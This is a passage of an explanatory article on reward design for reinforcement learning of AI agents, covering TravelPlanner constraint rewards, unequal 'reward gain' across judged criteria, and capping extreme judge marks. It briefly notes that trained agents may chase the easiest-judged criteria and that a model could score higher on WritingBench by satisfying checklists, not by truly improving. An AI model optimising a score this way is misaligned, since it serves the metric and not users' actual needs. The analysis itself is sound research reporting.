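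The closest test on travel showed no such collapse. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips with budgets, personal requirements and common-sense rules. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, met every constraint on 19.7% of trips before reinforcement learning. Training raised this to 62.8% with a sum as the reward and 60.9% with a strict pass/fail reward, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their two smaller models did best with a reward that started as the sum and later became strict.

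However, that sum included bonuses for meeting all the constraints, so an agent couldn't get the full score by meeting only the easy ones. The researchers had also checked that each training trip had a solution. An agent could therefore improve on every constraint at once, which is impossible when a user's wishes truly conflict.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

A weighted sum can also distort training because judges are more decisive about some criteria than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the average mark for answers that truly meet it minus the average mark for those that don't. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by this gain.

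Suppose a judge gives hotels with breakfast an average of 0.95 for that criterion and hotels without it 0.05, a difference of 0.9. Quiet is harder to judge from a listing, so quiet hotels average 0.6 and noisy ones 0.4, a difference of only 0.2. With the usual weights, breakfast adds 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the score and quiet adds 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. An agent trained on this score would gain twice as much from finding breakfast as from finding a quiet hotel, although breakfast has less than half the weight.

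Rescaling the marks would give every criterion the same gain, but dividing the marks for quiet by 0.2 also multiplies the judge's random errors in them by five. When Fan and colleagues equalised the gains using the correct labels, which an evaluator wouldn't normally have, rankings got worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. With a larger judge on a harder dataset, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0%.

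Capping extreme marks worked better. For each group of answers to the same request, the method finds a typical low mark and a typical high mark, then moves any mark outside that range to the nearer end. One very confident verdict can then no longer outweigh several moderate ones. The share of groups correctly ordered by how many criteria each answer meets rose from 75.3% to 77.2% in the first case and from 37.0% to 42.1% in the second. This test measures how well the method recovers the checklist's count, not what users prefer.

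The improvement was easier to see in training. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 out of 100 on the writing test WritingBench before training, 45.8 after training on an equally weighted average of raw marks, and 52.2 after training with capped marks. The difference was consistent across three training runs. But WritingBench also scores answers against criteria, so a model could have improved on it merely by getting better at satisfying checklists.
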